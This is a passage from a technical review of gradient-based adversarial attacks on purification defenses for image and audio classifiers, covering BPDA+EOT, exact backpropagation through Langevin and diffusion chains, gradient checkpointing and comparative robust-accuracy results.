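direction = sign Σᵢ ∇L(f(xᵢ), y), where xₙ = T(x)

The aim was to steer every image on the path toward a wrong label. After 1,000 steps of APGD, robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% the designers reported. This drop cannot all be attributed to the averaging, because the designers' figure came from a one-step attack on the bare classifier, and Croce and colleagues give no result for the ordinary identity attack. They generally advise differentiating through the full defense where possible and trying several substitutes where that fails.

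An attacker could do the same with a Langevin chain, for example by using every hundredth image. This would take 15 backward passes through the classifier per chain instead of one, which adds little computation compared with running the chain. But it might not help much, because images early in the chain are close to the attacked image. Their gradients resemble those of an attack on the bare classifier, and the perturbations from that attack mostly fade before the chain ends.

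### BPDA+EOT in recent evaluations

BPDA remains in use because it is convenient and takes little compute. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) proposed a purifier that moves an image toward a nearby peak of the data density, and used the identity attack as their main white-box test. They say the purifier is hard to differentiate because it combines repeated optimization with clipping. They fix its random numbers in advance and assume the attacker knows them, so the attack needs no averaging.

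| Farthest the purifier may move the image (ℓ2) | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20 BPDA steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 69.08% |

Robust accuracy rises by 21 points as the purifier is allowed to move the image farther. This is ambiguous in the same way as the results for longer Langevin chains, because moving the image farther may remove more of the perturbation and may also make the identity a less accurate approximation. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient is approximate, so they also ran the attack for 200 steps on 1,000 images. The result was 67.9%, so the extra steps made little difference, but they could not have corrected a systematic error in the gradient.

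In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) chose BPDA+EOT because differentiating through a diffusion model takes so much computation. Their defense purifies a recording lightly and then purifies it strongly only if the detector's score has shifted past a threshold. They used 20 attack steps with eight random runs each, on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings. One detector's equal error rate, where false alarms and misses are equally common, was 25%, compared with 4.25% in a larger test with an attack that ignored the defense. The adaptive attack kept the shift in score just below the threshold, and only about a third of the altered recordings triggered strong purification. Kayhan and Yan caution that more steps or more random runs might weaken the defense further.

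Even this crude gradient can expose a serious weakness. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how much it misses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran both BPDA+EOT and PGD+EOT, which takes gradients from a surrogate for the whole purification process. They treat PGD+EOT as the main test, following a 2023 evaluation by Lee and Kim. Both attacks used the limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with the same classifier and purifiers.

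| Diffusion purifier | Natural accuracy | BPDA+EOT | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.71% | 81.90% | 47.98% |
| GDMP | 92.45% | 79.88% | 36.72% |
| GNS | 90.10% | 88.40% | 56.05% |

The identity attack overstated robust accuracy by at least 32 points for each purifier, and by 43 for GDMP, but it ranked the three in the same order as the stronger attack. The results for DiffPure and GNS show that a purifier can keep more than 80% accuracy under BPDA+EOT and still lose a third or more of its correct labels under an attack with a better gradient. These purifiers are diffusion models, so the size of the gap does not carry over directly to a Langevin chain. Du and colleagues later made their own comparison for a Langevin chain, using the smooth version of the defense.

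## The exact gradient of a Langevin chain

The identity attack ignores J_T, the matrix of derivatives of the purified image with respect to the attacked image. An attacker who wants the full gradient has to compute J_T. The formula is short, but for the energy network in the 2021 defense it gives the identity matrix again, because of the network's activation function.

### From one step to 1,500

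To differentiate one Langevin step, x′ = x − (τ²/2)∇U(x) + τz, hold the noise z fixed. The first term gives the identity matrix I, the noise term gives nothing, and the middle term gives the Hessian ∇²U(x), the matrix of second derivatives of the energy:

M(x) = I − (τ²/2) ∇²U(x)

The Hessian describes curvature. It is positive along directions in which the image lies in a valley of the energy, and negative along directions in which the image lies on a ridge. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole chain is a product of K such matrices:

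J_T = M(x_{K−1}) · … · M(x₁) · M(x₀)

Here x₀ is the attacked image and x_k is the image after k steps. The noise affects J_T only by determining which images the chain visits, so each chain has its own J_T.

For a CIFAR-10 image, each M has more than nine million entries. The attacker never has to write one down. The backward pass starts from the loss gradient at the purified image, g = ∇_z L(f(z), y), and updates it once per step, from the last step to the first:

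g ← g − (τ²/2) ∇²U(x_k) g

The product ∇²U(x_k) g is the gradient of the single number gᵀ∇U(x_k) with g held constant, so standard software can compute it by differentiating through the energy network a second time. The starting value of g is the gradient that the identity attack uses. Computing the full gradient requires correcting this value 1,500 times, and each correction needs the image x_k from the forward run, which is why long chains use so much memory.

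### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Suppose an image consisted of a single number and the energy had the same curvature c everywhere. With τ = 0.01, the coefficient τ²/2 is 0.00005, so each step multiplies a small perturbation by 1 − 0.00005c.

| Curvature c | Factor per step | Factor after 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| +2,000 | 0.9 | about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁹ |
| +100 | 0.995 | about 0.0005 |
| +10 | 0.9995 | about 0.47 |
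| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.0005 | about 2.1 |
| −100 | 1.005 | about 1,800 |

A curvature of +100 corresponds to a valley in which likely pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,500 steps in such a valley, a change of 8/255 at the start of the chain would shrink to about 0.00002. On a ridge with curvature −100, the same change would grow to about 56, far outside the range of pixel values. No chain could stay on such a ridge for 1,500 steps, because it would slide off into a valley, where perturbations shrink again. With 500 steps on the ridge and 1,000 in a valley of curvature +100, the initial change would be multiplied by about 0.08.

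In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) traced vanishing and exploding gradients to the same kind of matrix product, which arises in recurrent networks because they apply the same function repeatedly to an internal state. They noted that when the product vanishes, the final state no longer depends on the initial one, typically because the network is settling into an attractor. Designers of Langevin defenses want this memorylessness, so a tiny gradient may accurately reflect that the chain has erased the perturbation.

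PGD can use a tiny gradient because it keeps only the sign of each entry. But the usual 32-bit format cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a factor of 10⁻⁶⁹ becomes zero, and PGD does not change a pixel value whose gradient is zero.

A real image has thousands of directions with different curvatures. The product shrinks the gradient most along steep valleys, shrinks it less along flat directions, and enlarges it along ridges. This steers the attack toward changes that survive purification, which the identity approximation cannot do. Pascanu and colleagues also showed that gradients can explode where a small change moves the state across the boundary between two basins of attraction. These boundaries are the most useful places for an attacker because crossing one can change the class of the purified image.

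### Why leaky ReLU gives back the identity

These corrections all depend on second derivatives, and the 2021 energy network has none to offer. Its activation function is leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative inputs by 0.05. The graph consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink. A network built from such units and linear layers is piecewise linear: it divides the space of images into regions, and within each region the energy has the form

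U(x) = aᵀx + b

The gradient is then the constant vector a, and the Hessian is zero. Each step moves every image in the region by the same amount, apart from the noise, so M = I. The product of 1,500 such matrices is also I. The second derivative does not exist on the boundaries between regions, but automatic differentiation uses the slope from one side and returns zero there too.

An attacker who differentiates through all 1,500 steps therefore gets exactly the BPDA gradient, but with much more computation. Du and colleagues state this equivalence in an appendix and attribute it to the zero second derivative. So having enough memory to differentiate through the original network would not, by itself, have strengthened the 2021 attack.

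The energy surface is still curved on a larger scale, as a polygon with many sides approximates a circle. All of the curvature lies in the kinks between regions of constant slope. When an image crosses from a region with slope a₁ into one with slope a₂, the output of the next step jumps by (τ²/2)(a₁ − a₂). The derivative on either side does not reflect this jump. Du and colleagues attribute the problem to the zero second derivative and do not analyse the jumps. Their consequences can be derived by combining the paper's observation with older work on estimating gradients.

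### A ridge that the gradient misses

The energy U(x) = −|x|, for an image with a single value x, shows what goes wrong. Two leaky ReLU units are enough to build it, since φ(x) + φ(−x) = 0.95|x|. The energy has a ridge at zero and falls away on both sides, so the Langevin step pushes x away from zero:

x′ = x + (τ²/2) · sign(x) + τz

For fixed noise, the derivative of this step is 1 wherever it exists. The derivative of the whole chain is also 1 for any noise, and so is the average derivative over any number of chains.

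The average final position has a steeper slope because moving the starting point to the right also raises the share of chains that end up on the right side of the ridge, where the energy pushes them farther right. Treating the 1,500 small steps as a continuous motion gives a slope of about 1.35 at x = 0. For a ridge ten times as steep, U(x) = −10|x|, it is about 9.5. The average of the per-chain derivatives is 1 in both cases.

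Suppose a classifier assigns the class by which side the chain ends on. On the steeper ridge, moving the starting point from 0 to 8/255 raises the share of chains that end on the right from 50% to about 64%. An attacker would want to make this change. But a confident classifier gives nearly constant scores for values well away from zero, so most chains contribute almost no gradient. The gradients of the few others measure only how the score changes near their own endpoints and don't account for the additional chains that would cross the ridge.

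The general problem is that differentiating each random outcome and then averaging can give a different answer from averaging first and then differentiating. The two agree for sufficiently smooth functions, but they can differ when the outcome jumps. Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, proved this for statistical models whose densities have jumps. They wrote the true gradient as a sum of two parts:

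gradient of the average = average of the gradients + contribution of the boundaries

Dropping the second part can give the wrong gradient, even though a random draw has no chance of landing exactly on a boundary. Lee and colleagues gave a one-dimensional example with a parameter θ. At θ = 0, the average of the gradients is 0, but the true gradient is about −4.2. The boundary contributes all of the difference, because changing θ changes how often the draws fall on each side.

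Such an error can make an optimizer stop in the wrong place. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) simplifies the counterexample to the function −θ²/2 plus a step that adds 1 when θ plus Gaussian noise is at least 0. The average of the gradients is −θ, so an optimizer that follows it stops at θ = 0, but the function's average value peaks at about θ = 0.37.

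Averaging more samples does not remove this bias, and agreement among them may even mislead. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, studied the problem in simulated robots, where collisions and friction cause jumps. Their simplest example is a step function with noise added to its input. Every sampled gradient is zero, so the variance is also zero, although the function's average over the noise has a positive slope. They conclude that the bias cannot be detected from variance alone. The same applies to the 2021 attack, which stopped improving at 20 to 30 chains. Agreement among chains rules out large random errors, but the gradients could still omit every jump.

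### Estimating the gradient without derivatives

An unbiased gradient for the original network does exist. Suh and colleagues show that an estimator that uses only function values, and no derivatives, remains correct when the function jumps. A Langevin chain already contains the noise that such an estimator needs. Within one linear region, moving the starting image by a small amount δ has the same effect as changing the first noise draw z₁ by δ/τ. The attacker can therefore run many chains and measure how the scores vary with z₁:

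∇F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) z₁ᵀ ] / τ

Each row of ∇F(x) holds the derivatives of one class score. This formula needs no backward pass and includes the jumps in all later steps, but it takes a huge number of chains. If a class score has a standard deviation of 1 across chains, one chain's estimate for one pixel value has a standard deviation of about 1/τ = 100, even after the attacker subtracts the average score. With a typical slope of 0.1, moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 in the right directions would shift the score by almost 10. Reducing the random error to the size of that slope would take about a million chains for each PGD step. Clever sampling could lower that number, but an estimate from 20 chains would be almost pure noise.

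### A smooth activation function

Du and colleagues took a different route and trained a new energy network with the same structure but a smooth activation function, SoftLeakyReLU:

φ(x) = (1 − a)x + a√(x² + e²) − ae, with a = 0.49 and e = 0.01

The constant a sets the difference between the slopes on the two sides, and e sets the width of the bend between them. The last term makes φ(0) equal 0. The slope is

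φ′(x) = 0.51 + 0.49x / √(x² + 0.0001)

It approaches 1 for large positive inputs and 0.02 for large negative ones, and it is 0.51 at zero. Differentiating once more gives

φ″(x) = 0.000049 / (x² + 0.0001)^(3/2)

This second derivative is 49 at zero and about 0.05 at a distance of 0.1. The curvature that leaky ReLU concentrates at a single point is now spread over a narrow band, where automatic differentiation can account for it.

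A network with one hidden layer shows how this curvature enters the Langevin chain. If U(x) = Σ v_j φ(w_jᵀx + b_j), the Hessian is

∇²U(x) = Σ v_j φ″(w_jᵀx + b_j) w_j w_jᵀ

Every term of the Hessian is zero with leaky ReLU, but with SoftLeakyReLU, each unit whose input is close to zero adds curvature along its own direction w_j. The Hessian then contains information about the bends near the current image, and the 1,500 corrections carry that information back to the attacked image.

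In the one-dimensional example, replacing the two leaky ReLU units with SoftLeakyReLU units and rescaling gives U(x) = −√(x² + 0.0001) + 0.01. The ridge is almost the same, but its top is now rounded, with a curvature of −100. A step that starts at the top multiplies a perturbation by 1.005, and a step that starts 0.1 away multiplies it by about 1.000005. Chains that stay near the ridge therefore have derivatives well above 1. Because the energy is smooth, the average of the per-chain derivatives equals the slope of the average final position, which is still close to 1.35.

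A very narrow bend would bring back much of the original problem. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, illustrate this with a steep S-shaped curve. The average of the sampled gradients is correct in theory, but it depends on rare samples that land on the steep part, where the gradients are enormous. A small batch usually contains none of these samples. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. If one chain in a thousand carried the whole gradient, a batch of 20 chains would miss it 98% of the time.

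How much such errors matter varies by application. Onoda and colleagues found that on standard robot-control tasks, reducing the variance of the gradient was enough for strong results, without detecting discontinuities. This gives limited reassurance about the 2021 defense, because a robot simulator is usually smooth between collisions and its derivatives still contain most of the dynamics. In a leaky ReLU energy, all of the curvature is at the kinks, and the derivative of the chain misses it.

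Du and colleagues offer a second explanation for the weak gradients of the original network. A signal that passes through five leaky ReLU units on their negative side is multiplied by 0.05⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The zero second derivative is a much better explanation. The shrinking signal cannot explain why the smooth network is easier to attack, because that network's slope on the negative side is only 0.02, which gives an even smaller factor of 0.02⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

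The new network also has different slopes from the old one, so it is not just a smoothed copy. Setting a = 0.475 would have kept the original slopes of 1 and 0.05. With that value, an attacker could test the original defense with less computation by running the leaky ReLU chain forward and using the second derivatives of a smoothed copy with the same weights in the backward pass. This would be BPDA with a closer approximation than the identity. It might fail if the bends were too narrow or the copy's gradients too noisy, but it would attack the network that the designers proposed. Du and colleagues leave defenses with non-smooth activations to future work.

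### The argument from chaos

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu expected the slight chaos in a long Langevin chain to frustrate gradient attacks. They measured it with the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim (1/t) · log( |δX(t)| / |δX(0)| ), as t grows without limit

Here δX(t) is the difference at time t between two chains that start from almost the same image and receive the same noise. The researchers multiplied the noise in each step by a factor η and computed λ for a range of η values. With little noise, λ was 0 and long chains produced oversaturated images. With a lot of noise, λ was positive and the images were noisy. Realistic images appeared only in a small window around η = 1, where λ had just become positive. Training and defense both use η = 1.

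They suggested that other chaotic transformations might make good defenses too.

The objection is that hiding the gradient behind chaos is gradient masking. A defense masks its gradients when it looks robust because they mislead the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist within the permitted limit. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes: gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary with the defense's randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode. A long chain with a leaky ReLU energy is susceptible to all three. Its automatic gradient omits the curvature, its noise changes from run to run, and the gradient of any smooth replacement contains a product of 1,500 matrices, which can vanish or explode.

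Chaos can also help an attacker. If the chain magnifies small changes, some small changes to the input will have large effects on the output. The defense is safe only if those effects don't change the image's class. The exponent can't establish this, because it measures how far two chains separate, not how the classifier labels the resulting images.

It also describes two chains with identical noise, whereas the defended classifier F averages over all possible noise. Two such chains may drift far apart while the distribution of purified images hardly changes. The gradient of F is then small even though the gradient of each chain is large, and the defense is robust near that image. But F may also have a substantial gradient that is hard to estimate from individual chains. The exponent can be positive in both cases, but only the first would justify confidence in the defense.

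On a piecewise-linear energy, the exact derivative of each step is the identity, so measuring chaos from derivatives alone would give λ = 0 at every noise level. Two chains can separate only when they lie in different regions and move by different amounts. The positive exponent in *Stochastic Security* therefore presumably reflects the jumps at region boundaries, which the automatic gradient leaves out.

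Chaos can ruin exact gradients. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the loss gradients of recurrent networks always diverge when their internal states settle into chaotic motion. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found similar behaviour in a simulated walking robot. With the randomness fixed, the loss became extremely sensitive to the control parameters as the simulation grew longer. Averaging over random runs made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the exact gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps, which averaging more gradients cannot offset for long. Suh and colleagues likewise found that, in long simulations of a double pendulum, gradient estimates from function values had lower variance than those from exact derivatives.

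Whether this happens in a Langevin defense depends on the size of the exponent as well as its sign. An exponent of 0.001 per step would magnify a difference about 4.5 times over 1,500 steps, which an attacker could probably average out. An exponent of 0.005 would magnify it about 1,800 times. A value just above zero is consistent with the milder case. The best evidence is that Du and colleagues reduced the smooth defense to about 6% with 20 chains per gradient, so its exact gradients were informative enough to defeat it despite any remaining chaos. The same may not be true of the original network, since the different activation and new training could have changed the exponent.

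### Early attacks through the sampling

Attackers had tried exact gradients on energy-based defenses in two cases before 2021, with discouraging results. Both cases involved short chains and models that also served as classifiers.

Du and Mordatch (2019) introduced a model now known as IGEBM in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. (This is Yilun Du, not the Yuan Du of the 2026 attack.) The model computes an image's energy under each class and picks the class with the lowest energy. They attacked images with 20 PGD steps on these energies, then purified each attacked image with ten sampling steps that could move it only a limited distance. They also tried PGD through the sampling steps and found that it was less successful than PGD that ignored them.

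Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, reused the logits of an ordinary classifier to define an energy:

U(x) = −log Σ_y exp( f(x)[y] )

The resulting model, JEM, is both the classifier and the purifier. Its designers tested it with zero, one and ten sampling steps, and gave the attacker gradients through the sampling procedure.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu later tested both models, with ten sampling steps, against the simple transfer attack that ignores the purifier.

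| Model | Natural accuracy, no sampling | Robust accuracy, no sampling | Natural accuracy, ten steps | Robust accuracy, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM | 47.14% | 32.19% | 48.85% | 36.74% |
| JEM | 92.82% | 9.29% | 90.93% | 12.55% |

Sampling raised robust accuracy by fewer than five points for either model. These results made Hill, Mitchell and Zhu distrust end-to-end gradients, because the transfer attack did at least as well as the original attacks, which took gradients through the sampling.

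Part of the difference may come from the amount of computation, because their standard attack used up to 50 PGD steps and Du and Mordatch used 20. But when Du and Mordatch compared the two kinds of attack themselves, the one with more information also did worse, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

Zero second derivatives do not readily explain the failure on JEM. Even if its logits were piecewise linear, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials would add curvature. Within each linear region, the Hessian would be

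∇²U(x) = −Cov_p( ∇f(x)[y] )

This is minus the covariance of the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities p. It is close to zero when the classifier is very confident and otherwise has negative eigenvalues, so the sampling step would enlarge perturbations along some directions. The end-to-end gradient would then differ from the identity approximation, and it could become unstable over several steps if the energy gradient had a large coefficient. The JEM paper notes that practitioners often choose this coefficient separately from the noise, so their balance can be very different from that in the 2021 defense.

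The attacks on IGEBM and JEM show that a correct derivative does not guarantee a strong attack. An evaluator can guard against this by also running the transfer attack and BPDA, and reporting the lowest robust accuracy from any of the attacks.

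## Backpropagating through long chains with limited memory

The full gradient requires the image from every step of the Langevin chain, but ordinary backpropagation stores much more than those images. As the chain runs forward, the software builds a computation graph that records every operation and the intermediate values the chain rule will need. The graph for a Langevin step is especially large because it must also record the backward pass through the energy network that computes ∇U. The backward computation starts at the last step, so the graphs of all 1,500 steps have to be in memory at once.

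Du and colleagues measured the attack's memory use for one CIFAR-10 image and the smooth energy network on a 16 GB graphics card. It grew in proportion to the number of steps, and the attack no longer fitted on the card after 150. If 150 steps nearly filled the card, 1,500 steps would need about 160 GB. Purifiers based on diffusion models take fewer steps but use larger networks. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found that ordinary backpropagation through such a purifier could not reach 30 steps with a batch of 16 images on a workstation card.

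### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing saves a few values during the forward run and recomputes the rest when the backward pass needs them. Tianqi Chen and colleagues described it in 2016 as a way to train deep networks. Du and colleagues apply it to a purification chain as follows:

1. Run the chain from the attacked image x₀ without recording a graph. Save each image x_k and each noise draw z_k in the computer's main memory.
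2. Classify the purified image x_K with a graph, and compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to x_K.
3. Load the last saved image and its noise, and run that single step again, this time with a graph.
4. Multiply g by the step's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives), then delete the graph.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier image. When the loop reaches x₀, g is the gradient with respect to the attacked image.

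This gives the same product of 1,500 matrices as ordinary backpropagation, but only one step's graph exists at any time. When the attacker averages logits over random chains, the loss depends on that average, so all the chains have to finish their forward runs before any backward pass starts. The attacker can then run the backward passes in batches small enough to fit in GPU memory.

The backward pass must replay the same noise to follow the chain that actually ran. With new noise, the recomputed chain would pass through different images, and the product would mix derivatives from unrelated chains. New noise does less harm if the attacker has saved every image, because the noise in a plain Langevin step affects the derivative only through x_k. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) make the same point about plain diffusion purifiers in *DiffBreak*. An attacker who saves only every tenth image needs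 the original noise to regenerate the nine in between. Some purifiers also use random numbers inside a nonlinear part of the step, where they affect the derivative directly.

Du et al. and Kang et al. both describe memory use as constant, but this refers only to the graph on the graphics card. The memory needed for saved images and noise still grows with K. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 four-byte numbers, so 1,500 images and 1,500 noise draws take 3,000 × 12,288 bytes, or about 37 MB per chain. Twenty chains take about 740 MB, which an ordinary computer can hold. For a 256 × 256 photograph, a single chain of the same length would take about 2.4 GB.

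Du and colleagues found that checkpointing roughly doubled the running time for the same number of steps. Rerunning each step adds one forward pass. That alone should less than double the running time, so some of the increase may come from moving images to and from main memory. Their attack on 510 CIFAR-10 images took four and a half days against the energy-based defense and nine days against a diffusion purifier.

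They could check their code against ordinary backpropagation only where the ordinary method fitted in memory. There, the gradients differed by only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷. A close match rules out many programming errors, but not necessarily one that both computations share. Automatic differentiation normally discards a gradient's graph once the gradient is computed. In a Langevin step, this would turn ∇U into a constant and the step's Jacobian into the identity matrix, so an attacker who forgot to override the default would be running BPDA without noticing. An attacker can test the gradient independently by changing one pixel value slightly, rerunning the chain with the same noise, and checking whether the loss changes as the gradient predicts.

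### Diffusion purifiers

Before 2026, most work on attacking long purification chains concerned diffusion models. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based defense, adds noise all at once and removes it in about 100 small steps. Each step uses a network that estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. The score plays the same role as −∇U in a Langevin step.

A diffusion purifier's network outputs the score directly, so differentiating a denoising step requires only the network's first derivatives. The corresponding step in an energy-based model requires second derivatives. The zero second derivatives that made exact gradients fail on the leaky ReLU energy therefore do not affect diffusion purifiers.

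The same tests include two variants. Blau and colleagues (2022) use a diffusion model with discrete time steps. GDMP adds guidance that pulls the image toward the attacked input at each step, so that heavy noise does not erase the subject.

### The adjoint method

The DiffPure paper uses the adjoint method to attack its own defense. This method treats purification as a continuous process governed by a stochastic differential equation. The attacker starts at the purified image and solves the equation backward in time with the same noise, updating the gradient at each step, so the intermediate images don't have to be saved.

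The result is exact if time is continuous, but a computer takes finite steps, and a backward step does not quite undo a forward one. Suppose there is no noise and each forward step removes 10% of a pixel value's distance from the bottom of a valley. The matching backward step adds 10% of the current distance, so a round trip multiplies the distance by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. After 100 steps, the reconstructed starting point is only 37% as far from the bottom as the true one. The method then evaluates the derivatives at images that the purifier never produced.

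Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show how much the choice of gradient method can affect measured robustness. Their clearest example is SODEF, a defense without a diffusion model that they could also differentiate directly. The classifier alone had 53.69% robust accuracy. With SODEF added, it had 57.76% under an attack with adjoint gradients and 49.28% under one with full gradients. SODEF therefore appeared to raise robust accuracy by about four points under the adjoint attack, although the full-gradient attack showed that it lowered robust accuracy by more than four.

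The adjoint method doesn't save time. When Du and colleagues ran it against DiffPure in 2026, it took 23 minutes per image, compared with 18 for their full-gradient attack. It lowered accuracy only from 93.33% to 91.67% on a small sample. Lee and Kim had measured 74.38% accuracy with adjoint gradients, so the 2026 run was probably unusually weak, and Lee and Kim's comparison is the better guide.

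### A surrogate with fewer steps

Lee and Kim proposed another way to save memory. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker uses a purifier with, for example, 10 steps instead of 100 and backpropagates through all of them as usual. Robust accuracy is then measured by running the finished adversarial images through the real purifier.

This surrogate process gives an exact gradient, but for a slightly different defense. Against DiffPure, it reduced robust accuracy to 46.84%, more than 27 points below the adjoint result. Against GDMP, it reduced robust accuracy to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA. Lee and Kim could differentiate DISCO, a purifier of another type, directly, and its robust accuracy fell from 47.18% under BPDA to zero.

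Using the coarser purifier as a surrogate weakens the attack somewhat. On the same 510 images, Du and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 50.59% for DiffPure with the surrogate and 41.76% with full gradients. The surrogate attack took only about four minutes per image, so it is a good first test. An evaluator who finds low robustness with it may not need the slower attack.

The same idea would be riskier for a long Langevin chain. To replace 1,500 steps with 150 while keeping the total noise and movement the same, the attacker would multiply τ by √10 and the gradient coefficient τ²/2 by 10, to 0.0005. Along a direction with curvature 5,000, each original step multiplies a perturbation by 0.75. The larger step multiplies it by −1.5, so the perturbation grows and changes sign at every step. A chain with even a few such directions would diverge, and the gradient would describe a process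 that barely resembles the defense.

### Segment-wise gradients and the dispute over DiffAttack

Kang and colleagues present DiffAttack as the first attack to use memory-efficient backpropagation against diffusion purifiers. It saves the images from both the noising and the denoising. Then, one segment at a time, it rebuilds the computation, passes the gradient back through it and frees the memory. Memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps.

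The attack also changes the loss:

L = L_class + λ · L_dev

Kang and colleagues worried that the gradient of the usual classification loss would vanish or explode in a computation thousands of layers deep, so they added a second loss term that acts at many intermediate steps. This term, the deviated-reconstruction loss, measures the distance between the noisy images in the forward process and the corresponding images in the reverse process. Increasing it pushes the purifier toward reconstructing a different picture.

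Du and colleagues credit DiffAttack with exact backpropagation in their main text, but argue in an appendix that it does not use full gradients and avoids applying the chain rule step by step. The DiffAttack paper contradicts the second claim, since its backward-pass equation and pseudocode both multiply the incoming gradient by the derivative of one step at a time. Du and colleagues also highlight a piece of DiffAttack's code as an approximation, but that code multiplies a step's output by the incoming gradient, adds up the products and differentiates the sum, which is a standard way to apply a Jacobian exactly.

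Two of their objections are stronger. An exact gradient of the combined loss still differs from the gradient of the classification loss, so the attack may use part of its limited perturbation to distort the image without changing its class. They also report that DiffAttack's code for DiffPure relies on the adjoint method, which a reader would not expect from the published algorithm. If they are right, the DiffAttack result for DiffPure was not obtained with the full gradient.

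The added loss seems to help little. Kassis and colleagues gave DiffAttack their own corrected gradients and compared it with the plain attack, taking a majority vote over ten purifications on CIFAR-10. DiffPure had 39.45% robust accuracy under both attacks. GDMP had 14.45% with the added loss and 16.80% without it, a difference of six images out of 256. On ImageNet, which has larger images, the added loss weakened the attack on one DiffPure classifier by more than nine percentage points.

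### What better gradients did to the measured accuracy

In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) also attacked DiffPure with checkpointed full gradients. They used 200 PGD steps with 20 random runs per step, which required 400,000 passes through the diffusion network for each image. The table lists their result with the others for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255.

| Purifier | Gradient | Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
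|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Identity (BPDA) | Du and colleagues | 86.08% |
| DiffPure | Adjoint | Lee and Kim | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | Surrogate | Lee and Kim | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack, with added loss | Kang and colleagues | 46.88% |
| DiffPure | Full | Li and colleagues | 45.83% |
| DiffPure | Full | Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% |
| DiffPure | Full | Du and colleagues | 42.75% |
| Discrete-time purifier | Identity (BPDA) | Du and colleagues | 76.47% |
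| Discrete-time purifier | DiffAttack, with added loss | Kang and colleagues | 54.69% |
| Discrete-time purifier | Full | Du and colleagues | 35.29% |
| GDMP | Identity (BPDA) | Lee and Kim | 75.59% |
| GDMP | Surrogate | Lee and Kim | 24.06% |
| GDMP | Full | Kassis and colleagues | 19.53% |

The identity attack overstated robust accuracy by more than 40 points for each of the three purifiers. The adjoint method also did badly. The remaining differences for DiffPure are too small to rank the attacks across papers, because with about 500 images, sampling alone gives a standard error of about two points, and the evaluations also differ in how they turn random purifications into a final label. Du and colleagues obtained higher accuracies when they re-scored DiffAttack's images using their own procedure. The main evidence for full gradients over the surrogate is their test of both attacks on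 the same images.

The advantage also appears on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. For DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier, robust accuracy was 40.93% under adjoint gradients, 28.13% under DiffAttack and 22% under the full-gradient attack of Du and colleagues. With a wider classifier, the figures were 44.39%, 31.25% and 34%, so the full-gradient attack was slightly weaker than DiffAttack. Du and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet images, which is too few to settle differences of this size.

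Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that BPDA overstates some purifiers' robustness more than others', which would make it unreliable for comparing defenses. They protected the same CIFAR-10 classifier with discrete-time diffusion models trained on other photographs.

| Purifier's training images | Natural accuracy | BPDA | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
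| CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 plus ImageNet images) | 90.43% | 43.33% | 37.89% |
| Food photographs | 82.75% | 36.86% | 7.65% |

The purifier trained on CIFAR-10 appears 33 points more robust than the one trained on CINIC-10 when both are attacked with BPDA. With full gradients, they are about equally robust, though the CINIC-10 purifier is slightly ahead.

Kassis and colleagues argue that full gradients do so much better because the purifier is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. The usual argument for purification assumes that the purifier always returns a natural-looking image, which leaves the attacker only the classifier's weaknesses. An attack that differentiates through the purifier can steer it toward outputs that the classifier gets wrong, whereas the identity attack treats it as fixed. They call this a theorem, but the proof mostly shows that the average gradient through the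 purifier is the gradient of the average outcome, and their experiments support the explanation more strongly.

They also tested an attack outside the 8/255 limit. Its changes are smooth across neighbouring pixels, so the purifier's noise masks them less easily. The attack restricts these changes by a measure of visual similarity instead. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications.

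### Errors in checkpointed attacks

Checkpointing gives exact gradients in theory, but an attacker can implement it incorrectly. Kassis and colleagues found several faults in earlier code that inflated measured robustness.

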